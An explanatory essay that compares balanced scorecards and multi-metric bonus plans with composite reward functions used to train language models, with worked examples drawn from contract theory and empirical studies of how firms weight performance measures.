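# Balanced Scorecards and Multi-Metric Bonus Plans as Precedents for Composite AI Rewards

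## Scorecard bonuses and composite rewards: how each one works

A balanced scorecard is a set of financial and nonfinancial measures by which a company judges a business unit or its manager. Robert Kaplan, an accounting scholar at Harvard Business School, and the consultant David Norton introduced it in 1992, and versions of it have since spread to thousands of companies, public agencies and nonprofits. Many firms also have a multi-metric bonus plan, whether or not they call it a scorecard, in which a manager's bonus depends on several measures, each with its own weight.

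AI developers use a method that looks similar. When they train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, they often score its answers in several ways, such as whether each answer was correct, short and in the required format, and add the scores into one number, the composite reward. In both cases, somebody chooses the measures, weights them and adds up a total, hoping that behaviour will move towards what the total is meant to represent.

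### The scorecard and its four perspectives

Kaplan and Norton sort the measures into four perspectives. The financial perspective covers what shareholders look at, such as profit and revenue growth. The customer perspective covers satisfaction, retention and on-time delivery. The internal process perspective covers defect rates and cycle times, and the learning and growth perspective covers areas such as employee skills and information systems.

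The idea of mixing financial and nonfinancial measures predates 1992. *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard* (Kaplan, 2010) traces it to a General Electric staff project of the 1950s, which proposed judging each division on profitability and seven nonfinancial measures, including market share, employee attitudes and public responsibility. General Electric never built the list into its line managers' incentives. Courts later convicted several of its units of price-fixing, and the managers blamed corporate pressure for short-term profit.

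Kaplan and Norton added the claim that nonfinancial measures change before profit does. Kaplan illustrates this with a chain from research on service companies: better employee training improves service, better service makes customers more satisfied, satisfied customers stay loyal, and loyalty raises revenue and margins. A company that watches only profit learns that it has neglected training only after it has lost money. In later versions of the method, managers first draw such a chain for their own strategy (a "strategy map") and then choose measures for each link.

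The chain is a hypothesis, and one of Kaplan's own examples casts doubt on it. Analog Devices, a semiconductor company whose internal scorecard was one of the models for his and Norton's, reported dramatic improvement on every quality measure it tracked while its share price fell by nearly 70% over three years. Kaplan concludes that the company's scorecard left out the links from quality to customers and from customers to sales, and that a scorecard must keep financial results at the top. His reading is fair, but the case also shows that leading measures can improve for years without producing the profit they are meant to lead to. A firm that tied bonuses to those measures would have paid them throughout.

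### From planning tool to pay

The 1992 article was about measurement. Using a scorecard to set pay creates another problem. The financial economist Michael Jensen objected in 2001 that a scorecard "gives no score". With several measures in each of four perspectives, a manager has no single figure to raise and no rule for trading one measure against another. Kaplan agrees that a company that wants to pay bonuses on measured performance must either use one measure or put weights on several. But he resists managing by that one number, and compares it to flying an airliner with a single instrument showing a weighted average of arrival time, fuel, altitude and distance from other aircraft. Nobody would want to board that plane, even though its pilot would have perfect incentives.

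By 1996, Kaplan and Norton were nonetheless arguing that a company would eventually have to tie incentive pay to the scorecard if it wanted the scorecard to change its culture. Later researchers therefore distinguish a basic scorecard, which only collects financial and nonfinancial measures, from one that also maps causes and effects. They call a scorecard full only if it also links every perspective to pay.

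It is hard to tell how many firms linked their scorecards to pay. Albertsen and Lueg reviewed 117 empirical studies from the scorecard's first twenty years in *The balanced scorecard's missing link to compensation* (2014). Thirty of the studies dealt with pay in some way, and six described in detail how the organisation turned scores into money. This may be as much because researchers did not ask about pay as because firms did not link scorecards to it. Most of what is known about paying on several measures comes from studies of bonus plans in general, of which scorecard plans are one type.

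### A branch manager's bonus, worked through

Suppose a bank branch manager has a target bonus of £20,000, which she earns by hitting every target exactly. Her plan has three measures: branch profit with a weight of 50%, customer satisfaction with 30%, and hours of staff training with 20%. Each weight is a share of the bonus on offer, and *Balancing Incentive Weights and Difficulty of Performance Targets* (Matějka and Ray, 2014) defines weights the same way. So £10,000 of her target bonus depends on profit, £6,000 on satisfaction and £4,000 on training.

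Each measure then needs three points. Below the *threshold* the manager earns nothing for that measure; at the *target* she earns the full amount; at the *maximum* her payout stops growing. In *Executive Compensation*, Murphy (1999) uses the term "incentive zone" for the range between threshold and maximum, where a little more performance brings a little more pay. Murphy analysed top-management plans at 177 listed US companies, using a 1996–97 survey, and found that the most common design set the threshold at 80% of the performance standard and the maximum at 120%. Practice does not seem to have changed much since. SHRM, the US human-resources association, still suggests a threshold at 80% or 90% of target performance and a maximum at 110% or 120%, and says payouts are usually capped at 150% or 200% of the target bonus.

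The points also need a line to join them. *Calibrating Incentives*, an article from Corporate Board Member, describes straight-line interpolation as the common choice, though some firms draw the line steeper above the target than below it. Tharp, in *The Design of an Incentive Payout Curve*, gives a straight line that will do for the example: the payout rises by 2.5 percentage points for each point of performance above the threshold, up to 150% of the target payout at 120% of target performance. Working backwards, the payout at the threshold must be 50%. For a performance of $x$ per cent of target, with $x$ between 80 and 120, the payout in per cent is therefore

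$$p = 50 + 2.5\,(x - 80).$$

At the end of the year the manager's results look like this.

| Measure | Weight | Threshold | Target | Maximum | Result | Payout | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch profit | 50% | £1.6m | £2.0m | £2.4m | £2.2m | 125% | £12,500 |
| Customer satisfaction (0–100) | 30% | 60 | 75 | 90 | 69 | 80% | £4,800 |
| Staff training (hours) | 20% | 400 | 500 | 600 | 380 | 0% | £0 |

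Profit reached 110% of target, so its payout is 50 + 2.5 × 30 = 125%. Satisfaction reached 92% of target and pays 80%. Training reached 76%, which is below the threshold, so it pays nothing. The three amounts add up to £17,300, or 86.5% of the target bonus.

The zero for training does not change the other two amounts, because the plan is additive. Murphy found that most plans with several measures are additive and that one can treat each measure as a separate small plan. Other plans multiply the measures, so the result on one scales the payment for another. Murphy's example is a bonus pool of 5% of income if the share price beats the median of a peer group, and 3% if it does not.

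The same arithmetic shows that the manager's reward for further improvement depends on more than the weights. Inside the incentive zone, each additional 1% of target earns her £250 for profit, £150 for satisfaction and £100 for training, in line with the weights. At the edges of the zone, the reward changes abruptly. Twenty more hours of training would have taken her to the threshold and earned her £2,000, but the next twenty would have earned only £400. Profit beyond £2.4m would have earned her nothing. The weights also do not show how hard each further 1% is to achieve. The central point of Matějka and Ray's analysis is that effort depends on both a target's weight and its difficulty, so a plan with sensible weights can still send effort to the wrong place if one of its targets is too easy or too hard.

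Many managers have fewer than three measures. In Matějka and Ray's surveys of 1,217 companies and business units, 55% had one performance target in their annual plan, 26% had two and 19% had three or more. Murphy found that fewer than half of his companies used a single measure, but he studied top-management plans at large listed corporations. Albertsen and Lueg's review describes a large US financial firm that judged its branch managers every quarter on between 25 and 36 items in six categories. Each category was rated below, at or above par, and much of the combining was left to superiors' discretion. A British plumbing and heating supplier in the same review set 16 targets and gave three points for a green result, one and a half for amber and none for red. The points counted toward a bonus twice a year.

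### Training a language model on a composite reward

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, each response receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The version that matters here compares several responses to the same prompt. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes the usual procedure, called Group Relative Policy Optimization. Developers have mostly used it with a single reward, typically for accuracy. Increasingly they add rewards for things like length and formatting, and they commonly train on the sum of all the rewards, weighted or unweighted.

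Suppose a developer wants a model that solves arithmetic problems correctly and does not ramble. The correctness term $c$ is 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The brevity term $b$ is 1 if the response stays under 200 words and 0 otherwise. Correctness is the primary term, the one that stands for the main goal, and brevity is auxiliary. The developer gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so that the composite reward is

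$$r = 0.7c + 0.3b.$$

The model now writes four responses to one problem. Suppose one is right and short, one right and long, one wrong and short, and one wrong and long, and they score 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, for an average of 0.5. The algorithm subtracts the average from each score and usually also divides by the spread of the scores, which is called group normalisation. The result is the response's advantage, which is positive for the two correct responses and negative for the two wrong ones. The algorithm then changes the model's internal parameters to make the pieces of text in the positive responses more probable and those in the negative ones less probable. Scores further from the average have a larger effect. A limit on each update removes any gain from moving a probability too far in one step. The cycle then repeats many times with new prompts.

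This procedure has no equivalent of a target. A response's score matters only relative to the others in its group, so a term's effect depends on what else the model wrote, even though the weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3. If all four responses are correct, the correctness term adds 0.7 to each score, and only brevity separates them. If all four are wrong, correctness again makes no difference, and the update favours short wrong answers over long ones.

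Real reward terms don't always run from 0 to 1. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call external tools. The format term was 0 or 1, depending on whether the output had the required structure, and the correctness term ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool's name and parameters matched a reference. If the two terms are added with equal weights, the correctness term can move the total six times as far as the format term. The branch manager's plan avoids this because the payout line converts pounds, survey points and hours into percentages of target before any weight applies.

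### The two side by side

| | Multi-metric bonus plan | Composite reward |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the weights | The board for top executives; head office or a superior for a branch manager | The developers who train the model |
| Who responds | A manager who can read the plan | The policy, through updates to its parameters |
| What the response consists of | Decisions over the period about where to put effort | A change in the probability of each possible response |
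| How often the weights change | Typically when the firm redraws its annual plan, sometimes more often | When the developers choose to; often constant within a formula |

The evidence for the last row is thinner than for the others. Most bonus plans run for a year, which gives firms a natural time to revise them, but revisions follow no fixed schedule. *Choice and Change of Measures in Performance Measurement Models* (Malina and Selto, 2003) follows a large US equipment manufacturer that scored its distributors on several measures and meant to base part of their rewards on the scores. The manufacturer changed both the measures and the weights after it began using the system. The financial firm with the long list of measures for its branch managers kept switching its rating schemes and eventually dropped the plan. On the AI side, Liu and colleagues write the weights as constants, but a developer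 can choose new ones for the next training run.

Accounting researchers and economists have studied multi-metric bonus plans for decades, using surveys, company records and experiments. Composite rewards for language models are recent, and developers still set many weights by trial. The evidence about managers may not predict what trained models will do. Suppose a bank raises the weight on customer satisfaction from 30% to 40% and its branch managers let profit slip. A developer who raises the weight on brevity from 0.3 to 0.4 would have reason to expect correctness to slip too if the managers' behaviour came mostly from the arithmetic of a weighted total, which the developer's reward shares. The developer would have less reason to expect this if the behaviour came mostly from what people bring to a plan, such as a dislike of risk or their own idea of what the bank wants.

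## What contract theory says about weighting several measures

Economists have worked since the 1970s on how to pay someone whose effort the payer cannot see. In their models the payer, such as a bank, is the principal, and the person doing the work, such as a branch manager, is the agent. The agent decides how hard to work and on what. The principal sees only measures, each of which reflects the agent's effort plus noise, meaning anything else that affects it. The models treat the arithmetic of a weighted total separately from the agent's preferences, mainly a dislike of risk and effort, so one can remove a preference and see which results still hold.

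### When a further measure helps

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, started with a principal who sees only the outcome of the work. A flat wage gives the agent no reason to try. Pay that depends on the outcome does, but it also exposes her to luck, so the principal has to pay her extra for bearing that risk. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is expected to run before it breaks down. With the numbers he chose, an owner who could watch the repairman would ask for one unit of effort and pay a flat wage. If the owner sees only when the machine breaks down, he does best with pay that rises with running time, and the repairman puts in half a unit of effort.

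Suppose the owner can also find out which component failed, and the repairman has no control over some of them. The best contract now uses this information too. For the same running time, it pays more if the fault lay in a component outside the repairman's control. Holmstrom proved the general result behind this: an additional signal can make both parties better off if and only if it is informative, that is, if it reveals something about effort that the outcome does not already reveal. In symbols, a signal $y$ adds nothing to an outcome $x$ when the probability of seeing both, given effort $a$, factors as

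$$f(x,y;a) = g(x,y)\,h(x;a),$$

because effort then appears only alongside $x$. Accounting researchers call this the informativeness principle.

The result covers even very noisy signals, such as a supervisor's vague impression of the agent's diligence. Tying pay to that impression adds luck to the agent's income, but the principal can make the amount of money at stake very small. As the amount shrinks, the burden of the extra risk falls faster than the incentive does, so some amount is always worth paying. Holmstrom concludes that even the most casual supervision is of use.

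The principle also conflicts with the common management accounting rule that people should answer only for results they control. *Determinants of Performance Measure Choices in Worker Incentive Plans* (Ittner and Larcker, 2002) cites a 1988 model by Antle and Demski on this point. A branch manager has no influence over rival banks' profits, but a plan can sensibly take them into account because they help to show whether a good year was due to her or to the market. The bonus pool in Murphy's example, which grows when the company's share price beats that of its peers, follows the same logic.

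Holmstrom's result assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect or write into the contract, and that the contract can take any form. If a firm uses only linear formulas, an informative measure may be of no use to it. The proof shows only that the signal's value is positive, so the value may be tiny. The proof also assumes that the agent's best level of effort can be found by checking that small changes would not help her. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (2018) revisits the result without that assumption.

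### Sensitivity and noise

A firm that knows a measure deserves some weight must still decide how much. In Banker and Datar's 1989 model, as Ittner and Larcker summarise it, a measure's relative weight depends on its sensitivity (how far it moves on average when the agent's action changes) and its precision (the inverse of its variance).

The simplest way to get numbers from this idea is a linear model. It assumes a linear contract, an agent with exponential utility (a convenient way to represent her attitude to risk), and normally distributed noise. Accounting researchers abbreviate these assumptions as LEN, as in *Aggregation and Measurement Errors in Performance Evaluation* (2004). The agent's pay is a fixed sum plus a weight times each measure. Each weight is a rate of pay per unit of its measure, so the weights need not add up to 100% as they did in the branch manager's plan. Risky pay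 is worth less to the agent than its average, by $\tfrac12 r$ times its variance, where $r$ is her risk aversion.

Suppose a bank wants its branch manager to sell loans. Effort $e$ is worth $e$ to the bank and costs the manager $\tfrac12 e^2$, and her risk aversion $r$ is 1. The sales figure rises by one for each unit of effort and has a noise variance of 0.25. If it is the only measure, the best weight is 0.80. She then puts in 0.80 units of effort, and the surplus (the value of the work minus her costs of effort and risk) is 0.400.

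If the bank also bases her bonus on her supervisor's impression, which rises by one for each unit of effort but has a noise variance of 4, the best weights become 0.76 on sales and 0.05 on the impression. The ratio is 16 to 1 because the impression has sixteen times the variance. If the impression were twice as sensitive to effort, the ratio would be 8 to 1. The surplus rises to 0.405. As Holmstrom's result implies, the noisy measure is worth using, but the bank would do better without it if collecting it cost more than 0.005.

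### Congruity

That example had only one kind of work. Real managers do several, and even a very precise measure can reward those kinds of work in the wrong proportions. Congruity is the degree to which raising a measure also raises what the principal values. Feltham and Xie (1994) analysed it, as did Baker in a series of papers from 1992 to 2002. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) restates their main results in one notation and applies them to scorecards.

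One of Budde's numerical examples fits the branch manager. Suppose she divides her effort between selling and customer service, and a unit of either is worth 1 to the bank in the long run. Each unit of selling raises this year's branch profit by 2, but each unit of service raises it by only 1. Assume she does not mind risk and that effort on one task does not make the other harder. If profit is the only measure, its best weight is 0.6. She then puts in 1.2 units of selling and 0.6 of service, although the bank would like one unit of each. The surplus is 0.9, compared with 1.0 under the ideal division.

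Baker's index of congruity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Here they are $d = (1, 1)$, the value of the two tasks to the bank, and $y = (2, 1)$, their effect on profit. The index is 1 if the measure rewards the tasks in the right proportions and 0 if raising the measure does nothing for the bank. Budde squares the cosine and extends it to several measures. In this example the square is 0.9, which is also the share of the ideal surplus that the bank can get. The two are always equal in his model.

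The best weight on a single measure is $(d \cdot y) / (y \cdot y)$, which also shrinks as the angle between $d$ and $y$ widens. A badly aligned measure should therefore get a small weight even if it has no noise and the manager is risk-neutral. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) describe a similar result from an early model by Baker. In that model, the agent acts differently in different circumstances, the accounting system misstates what some of those actions contribute to profit, and the employer's best response is to weaken incentives across the board.

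### Several tasks competing for effort

Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how he moved from models concerned narrowly with pay for performance to models in which employees have many tasks and firms use much besides money to direct them. His 1991 article with Milgrom was a large part of that change.

Their model, in its simplest form, has one measure for each task. The measures are $x = e + \varepsilon$, where $e$ is the list of efforts and $\varepsilon$ is noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Pay is a fixed sum plus a weighted sum of the measures, $\alpha + \beta^\top x$. The agent's cost of effort is $\tfrac12 e^\top C e$. The off-diagonal entries of $C$ are cross-costs, which are positive when work on one task makes work on the other more tiring or takes time from it. The tasks are worth $b^\top e$ to the principal.

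The agent works on each task until one more unit of effort costs her as much as it earns, which gives $Ce = \beta$. The principal, who knows she will do this, chooses the weights that make the surplus as large as possible:

$$b^\top e - \tfrac12 e^\top C e - \tfrac12\, r\, \beta^\top \Sigma \beta.$$

The fixed sum $\alpha$ drops out, since it only divides the surplus between the two parties. Substituting $e = C^{-1}\beta$ and setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights:

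$$\beta = (I + rC\Sigma)^{-1} b.$$

Suppose the bank measures selling by the sales figure, with a noise variance of 0.25, and service by a customer survey, with a noise variance of 4. Each unit of either task is worth 1, so $b = (1, 1)$, and $r$ is 1. With no cross-cost, $C$ is the identity matrix and each weight is $1/(1 + \text{variance})$, which is 0.80 for sales and 0.20 for the survey. Now suppose the cross-cost is 0.25. The table gives the results in the same units as before.

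| Case | Weight on sales | Weight on survey | Selling effort | Service effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-cost, best weights | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Cross-cost 0.25, weights unchanged | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Cross-cost 0.25, weights from the formula | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Cross-cost 0.25, no weight on survey | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
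| Cross-cost 0.25, agent indifferent to risk | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the bank ignores the cross-cost and keeps the old weights, the manager stops providing service. Selling 0.80 units raises the cost of the first bit of service to 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, exactly what the survey pays. Under the formula, the bank corrects this mainly by cutting the weight on sales from 0.80 to 0.65, even though the sales figure is as precise as before. If the survey were as precise as the sales figure, both weights would be 0.76.

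This is because the bank has two ways to get more service. It can pay more for the survey score, or it can pay less for sales, so that the manager gives up less by turning to service. Paying more for a survey with a variance of 4 makes her pay depend heavily on luck, and the bank has to compensate her for that risk. The noisier the survey, the more the bank relies on cutting the weight on sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom state a general result for tasks that compete for an agent's time, which is that strong incentives for the other tasks become less desirable as one task gets harder to measure.

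The formula is valid only if the agent should put some effort into every task, and in the fourth row of the table she should not. If the bank drops the survey and pays for sales alone, the surplus is 0.40, compared with 0.34 from the formula. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that getting any effort on a task has a fixed cost, because the weight must be large enough to cover what even the first unit costs the agent. With selling at 0.80, the survey weight has to pass 0.20 before the manager does any service. At that weight the bank already bears a risk cost of 0.08 and gets no service in return. At a lower cross-cost, such as 0.1, the bank would do better to keep the survey.

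An informative measure therefore ends up with no weight. This is consistent with Holmstrom's earlier result, because that result allowed contracts of any shape and this model allows only linear ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom defended linear contracts in a 1987 paper, which showed that a linear contract is the best possible one if the agent adjusts her effort continuously and can see her results accumulate. They think these conditions suit pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. The defence fits a sales commission better than a bonus with a threshold and a cap, because a manager who sees that she has already reached the cap no longer has a bonus incentive to keep working.

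The last row of the table sets $r$ to zero. The noise then disappears from the formula, and each measure's weight equals the value of its task ($\beta = b$). Effort on selling and on service is 0.80 each, which is what the bank would choose if it could dictate effort directly. The cross-cost remains but no longer distorts effort, because the manager now weighs the tasks as the bank does. If each task has a measure that is accurate on average and the agent is indifferent to risk, the designer needs to know only what each task is worth. A trained model has no obvious counterpart to a manager's dislike of uncertain income, so this special case may matter more for composite rewards than for bonuses.

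However, Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the best weights can be low even without risk aversion. Suppose the agent can inflate a measure at some cost to herself, which wastes resources and produces nothing. A risk-neutral principal and agent would then also want weaker incentives, to limit the waste, and one can choose the cost of manipulation so that the best weights are exactly the same as with noise. In that version, the term $r\Sigma$ represents how easy a measure is to fake.

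### Work that has no measure

Suppose the bank has no survey, but the manager likes helping customers enough to do some of it unpaid. Holmstrom and Milgrom work out this case for teachers, who can raise test scores in basic skills or teach higher-order thinking, which tests do not capture. Write the sales figure's noise variance as $\sigma^2$ and number the tasks 1 for selling and 2 for service. The best weight on sales is

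$$\beta_1 = \frac{b_1 - b_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

The numerator is the value of selling minus the value of the service that each unit of selling displaces. With the earlier numbers, the weight on sales is 0.61. Even if the sales figure contained no noise, the weight would be 0.75 rather than 1. If the cross-cost is large enough, the numerator turns negative, and the bank would want to penalise sales if it could. If selling instead made service easier, with a cross-cost of −0.25, the best weight on sales would be slightly above 1. The best weight therefore depends largely on whether the measured and unmeasured work compete.

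In the extreme case, effort is a single stock of attention that the agent can divide freely between two tasks. She works only on the one that pays more at the margin, so the principal must pay the same rate for both to keep her working on both. If one task cannot be measured, its rate is zero, so the other's must be zero too.

Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable for the homeowner. They assume that the job is worth nothing without courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure. They also assume that a builder on a fixed fee is willing to do a certain amount of work and will do it the way the client prefers. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead the builder to focus entirely on punctuality, so the best contract is a fixed fee, even if the builder is indifferent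 to risk. The answer would change if the builder did nothing extra without pay, or if the client would accept a rude but punctual builder.

They use the same argument to explain why companies tie pay to results less strongly for employees than for independent businesses. Much of an employee's work maintains things whose value is hard to measure, such as equipment or customer goodwill. Strong incentives for current sales would lead an employee to neglect these things if the company owns them, but an agent who owns them has her own reason to look after them, so strong sales incentives are safe. In the fast-food chains they cite, franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive on sales or profit. This fits the theory, but they do not test it against other explanations, such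 as differences between people who buy franchises and people who take salaried jobs.

In these models, the principal has options besides changing the weights. She can forbid the competing activity, as offices do when they ban personal calls. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that such bans should be more common where performance is hard to measure and is therefore only weakly rewarded. The principal can also split the work between two people, giving the easily measured tasks to one with strong incentives and the rest to the other with weak ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that this split isn't possible when one worker is responsible for both the quantity and the quality of a single product.

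### When a balanced set of measures is enough

Managers have far more tasks than any scorecard has measures. Budde asked when fewer measures than tasks are enough. He defines a set of measures as *balanced* if the agent cannot change one of them without changing either another measure in the set or the principal's true objective.

The bank's profit figure fails this test on its own, because the manager can move one unit of effort from service to selling and raise profit by one without changing the bank's long-run value. If the bank adds a survey that rises by one for each unit of service, the same move lowers the survey by one, so the pair is balanced. With a weight of one half on each measure, the manager puts in one unit of selling and one of service, and the surplus reaches its ideal level of 1.0.

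Budde proves that this holds in general. If a set of measures is balanced and the principal can write every measure into the contract, some weights will produce the ideal efforts. If in addition no measure is redundant, every measure gets a nonzero weight, so a firm loses something by leaving one out of the formula. Budde argues that with a balanced scorecard and the right weights, a business unit that excels on a few objectives and falls short on the rest can earn a large bonus only by luck, because no manager would gain by aiming for that result. This answers a worry Kaplan and Norton raised in 1996, that a formula could pay such bonuses.

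Budde's proof has a gap that is easy to close. He claims the first part for any balanced set, including sets with redundant measures. For example, a bank might value both selling and service but have only two surveys, both of which respond to service alone. The surveys always move together, so they satisfy his definition, but no weights on them will motivate any selling. The result holds if no measure duplicates the others.

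The theorem also does not guarantee weights that a firm would consider sensible. If the bank replaced the survey with the number of new accounts opened, which responds only to selling, profit and new accounts would also be a balanced pair. But the right weights would be 1 on profit and −1 on new accounts, so the bank would have to cut the manager's pay for each account she opened.

The most important assumption is that the manager is indifferent to risk, which Budde says he assumes in order to isolate congruity. Including risk aversion changes the best weights considerably. If the profit figure and the survey have the earlier noise variances of 0.25 and 4, and $r$ is 1, the best weights are 0.55 on profit and 0.09 on the survey, instead of 0.50 each. The manager then puts in 1.11 units of selling and 0.64 of service, close to the 1.2 and 0.6 under a plan that ignores the survey. The two measures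 are still balanced in Budde's sense, but the survey is too noisy for the bank to give it much weight. Budde expects a similar trade-off between congruity and precision where superiors reward managers on noisy judgements, even if everyone is indifferent to risk, because noise raises the bonus that superiors must credibly promise.

### What the models predict

In the linear model, a manager's effort on a task rises with that task's weight and falls with the weight on any task that competes with it. This is the first prediction to check against the evidence. It holds whether or not the manager is risk-averse, but it assumes that effort is burdensome to the manager and that the manager understands the plan.

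Contract theory predicts that strong incentives for measured work will reduce effort on unmeasured work when the two compete for attention. The size of the effect depends on how much harder effort on one task makes effort on the other, which nobody observes directly. A study that finds no neglect may therefore have looked at tasks that support each other. A sharper test compares people who do the same mix of work under weaker and stronger incentives for the measured part.

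The claim that weak incentives, or none, can be best is harder to test. Many firms pay salaries with little or no bonus, as the theory predicts where important work is hard to measure, but they might do so out of habit or to satisfy a union. To show that a weak incentive was the right one, a researcher has to know what the firm would have gained or lost under a stronger one. Firms' choice of measures is just as hard to interpret. In their survey of 607 worker plans, Ittner and Larcker found that informativeness affected the choice, but so did union representation and the wish to tie bonuses to what the firm could afford.

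## How firms choose measures and set their weights

According to contract theory, a firm should put more weight on a measure that responds strongly to the manager's effort, contains little noise and rises with the firm's value. If firms do this, their weights reflect decades of practical judgement about trade-offs similar to those in weighting the terms of an AI reward, but bonus plans are a poor model to copy if the weights come from habit, politics or the managers' own interests.

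Researchers have mostly studied this question by comparing firms. They record each firm's measures, and sometimes the weights, and look for firm characteristics that correlate with them.

Most bonus money depends on financial results. In the surveys by Matějka and Ray, which mainly covered private US companies, financial targets accounted for 65% of the average target bonus, a superior's subjective judgement for 16% and nonfinancial targets for 14%. The other 5% depended on a parent company's results or other factors. Listed companies that use both kinds of measure give nonfinancial ones more weight. Hodgson and Jones, in *What Companies Reward*, a report for the business research group The Conference Board, put the typical split in annual plans in 2025 at 70% financial to 30% nonfinancial in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In the broader Russell 3000 it was closer to 75 to 25.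 Both splits cover only companies that disclose their weights, and a little over two-fifths of companies in each index used financial measures alone.

### What goes with more nonfinancial weight

Ittner, Larcker and Rajan (1997), in *The choice of performance measures in annual bonus contracts*, studied the bonus contracts of chief executives. They found that firms relied more on nonfinancial measures if they faced more regulation, followed a strategy of innovation, had adopted quality programmes or had noisier financial measures. Contract theory predicts the result on noise. The results on innovation and quality fit with congruity, because this year's profit records the cost of research or better quality but little of the benefit.

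Two other factors they tested made no detectable difference. One was financial distress, which might push a firm towards financial measures because it needs profit urgently. The other was the value of the CEO's shareholding relative to salary and bonus.

Recent filings show a similar pattern. Hodgson and Jones found that nonfinancial measures made up more than a third of the weight in energy and utilities, which are heavily regulated, and 30% in health care. Among companies with revenue under $100 million, nonfinancial measures made up half the weight, and 62% of these companies used no financial measure in their annual plans. Many small listed companies have little profit to measure. For example, a biotechnology firm still testing its first drug can judge its managers better by clinical trials and regulatory approvals than by its accounts. These figures are raw averages by sector and size,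 so they do not separate one cause from another.

Losses may matter for a different reason, which is that they make a CEO more likely to leave. A manager who expects to leave soon has little incentive to do work that will only raise profit later. Some nonfinancial measures predict later profit, so a firm can use them to reward that work now. In *Employment Horizon and the Choice of Performance Measures*, Matejka, Merchant and Van der Stede (2007) tested this idea on the 2001 filings of 869 US companies with annual bonus plans, 469 of which had lost money for one to five years in a row. The researchers recorded whether each filing mentioned any nonfinancial measure, including individual performance, in the CEO's bonus. They then estimated what the shares of firms mentioning one would have been if the firms had been alike in size, earnings volatility and other respects.

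| Profit record up to 2001 | Share mentioning a nonfinancial measure | Estimated share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| High profits | 37% | 29% |
| Low profits | 32% | 28% |
| One loss year | 30% | 42% |
| Two loss years | 31% | 43% |
| Three loss years | 42% | 63% |
| Four loss years | 44% | 69% |
| Five loss years | 61% | 61% |

Before the adjustment, firms with only one or two loss years mentioned nonfinancial measures less often than highly profitable firms did, largely because profitable firms are bigger and bigger firms use more nonfinancial measures. After the adjustment, the firms with one or two loss years mentioned these measures more often. The evidence is stronger for firms with longer runs of losses.

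A mention in a filing also doesn't show how much weight a measure carries. Matejka and colleagues therefore surveyed business school graduates about 141 companies and divisions, 74 of them loss-making, and asked for the weights as percentages. Nonfinancial measures carried more weight in loss-making entities that expected further losses and in entities that worried about keeping their managers. The sample was small and not random, as they acknowledge, but the results support the same explanation with better data on weights.

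They disagree with the 1997 study on financial distress. Distressed firms in their sample were about 20 percentage points less likely to use nonfinancial measures. They found this using the same bankruptcy score as Ittner and colleagues, but the result disappeared under three other measures of distress, so neither finding settles the matter.

Most early studies, including one by Bushman, Indjejikian and Smith in 1996, looked at CEOs or business units and sorted measures into broad classes such as financial and nonfinancial. Ittner and Larcker questioned this practice in their work on the pay of ordinary employees. Their data came from a consortium that identified about 2,200 incentive plans and surveyed them between 1991 and 1993. Among the 607 plans they analysed, 52% used accounting measures, 48% quality, 38% cost, 34% volume, 25% productivity and 23% safety. The factors that predicted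 the use of one measure often failed to predict the use of another, even within the same class. A study of only the overall weight on "nonfinancial" measures may therefore combine choices that firms make for quite different reasons.

Some of those reasons have little to do with information about effort. Ittner and Larcker found that choices varied with union representation, the firm's ability to pay, whether managers had helped design the plan, and whether the firm wanted to upgrade its workforce. Compensation specialists also value "line of sight", which means that workers can see how their own actions change their bonus. A machine operator can see this with accidents or absences, but hardly with company profit.

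Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004), in *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, came closer to testing the theory directly. They surveyed department managers at car dealerships, who could each report up to three bonuses set by a formula based on a performance measure. The managers answered five questions about each measure, two about how risky it was and three about whether it encouraged short-term thinking, cooperation between departments, and manipulation.

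Dealerships seemed to attach the largest bonus to the best measure available, judged by its risk, distortion and openness to manipulation, and to use second and third bonuses to make up for its weaknesses, especially to encourage cooperation and discourage manipulation. Discretionary bonuses and promotions served similar purposes. For example, a used-car manager paid on her department's profit might refuse to help the new-car department, and a smaller bonus on the whole dealership's profit would give her a reason to help. Gibbs and colleagues admit that no formal model produces this rule, though it seemed sensible to the managers and consultants they spoke to. One weakness of the study is that the same managers described both the bonuses and the measures, and a manager who earns a large bonus may think well of the measure behind it.

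### Weights and targets together

All of this work treats the weight as the thing that directs effort. Matějka and Ray's point that the difficulty of the target also matters comes from a model in which a manager works on two tasks, each with its own target. She earns a fixed amount for hitting a target and nothing for missing it. Her effort on task $i$ satisfies

$$e_i = \frac{w_i b}{c_i}\, g(e_i - t_i),$$

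where $b$ is the total bonus, $w_i$ the weight on the task, $c_i$ the cost of effort and $t_i$ the target. The function $g$ describes the noise in the measure. Its value at $e_i - t_i$ is the increase in her chance of hitting the target from one more unit of effort. That increase is largest if her effort is right at the target, and it shrinks as the target becomes either much easier or much harder.

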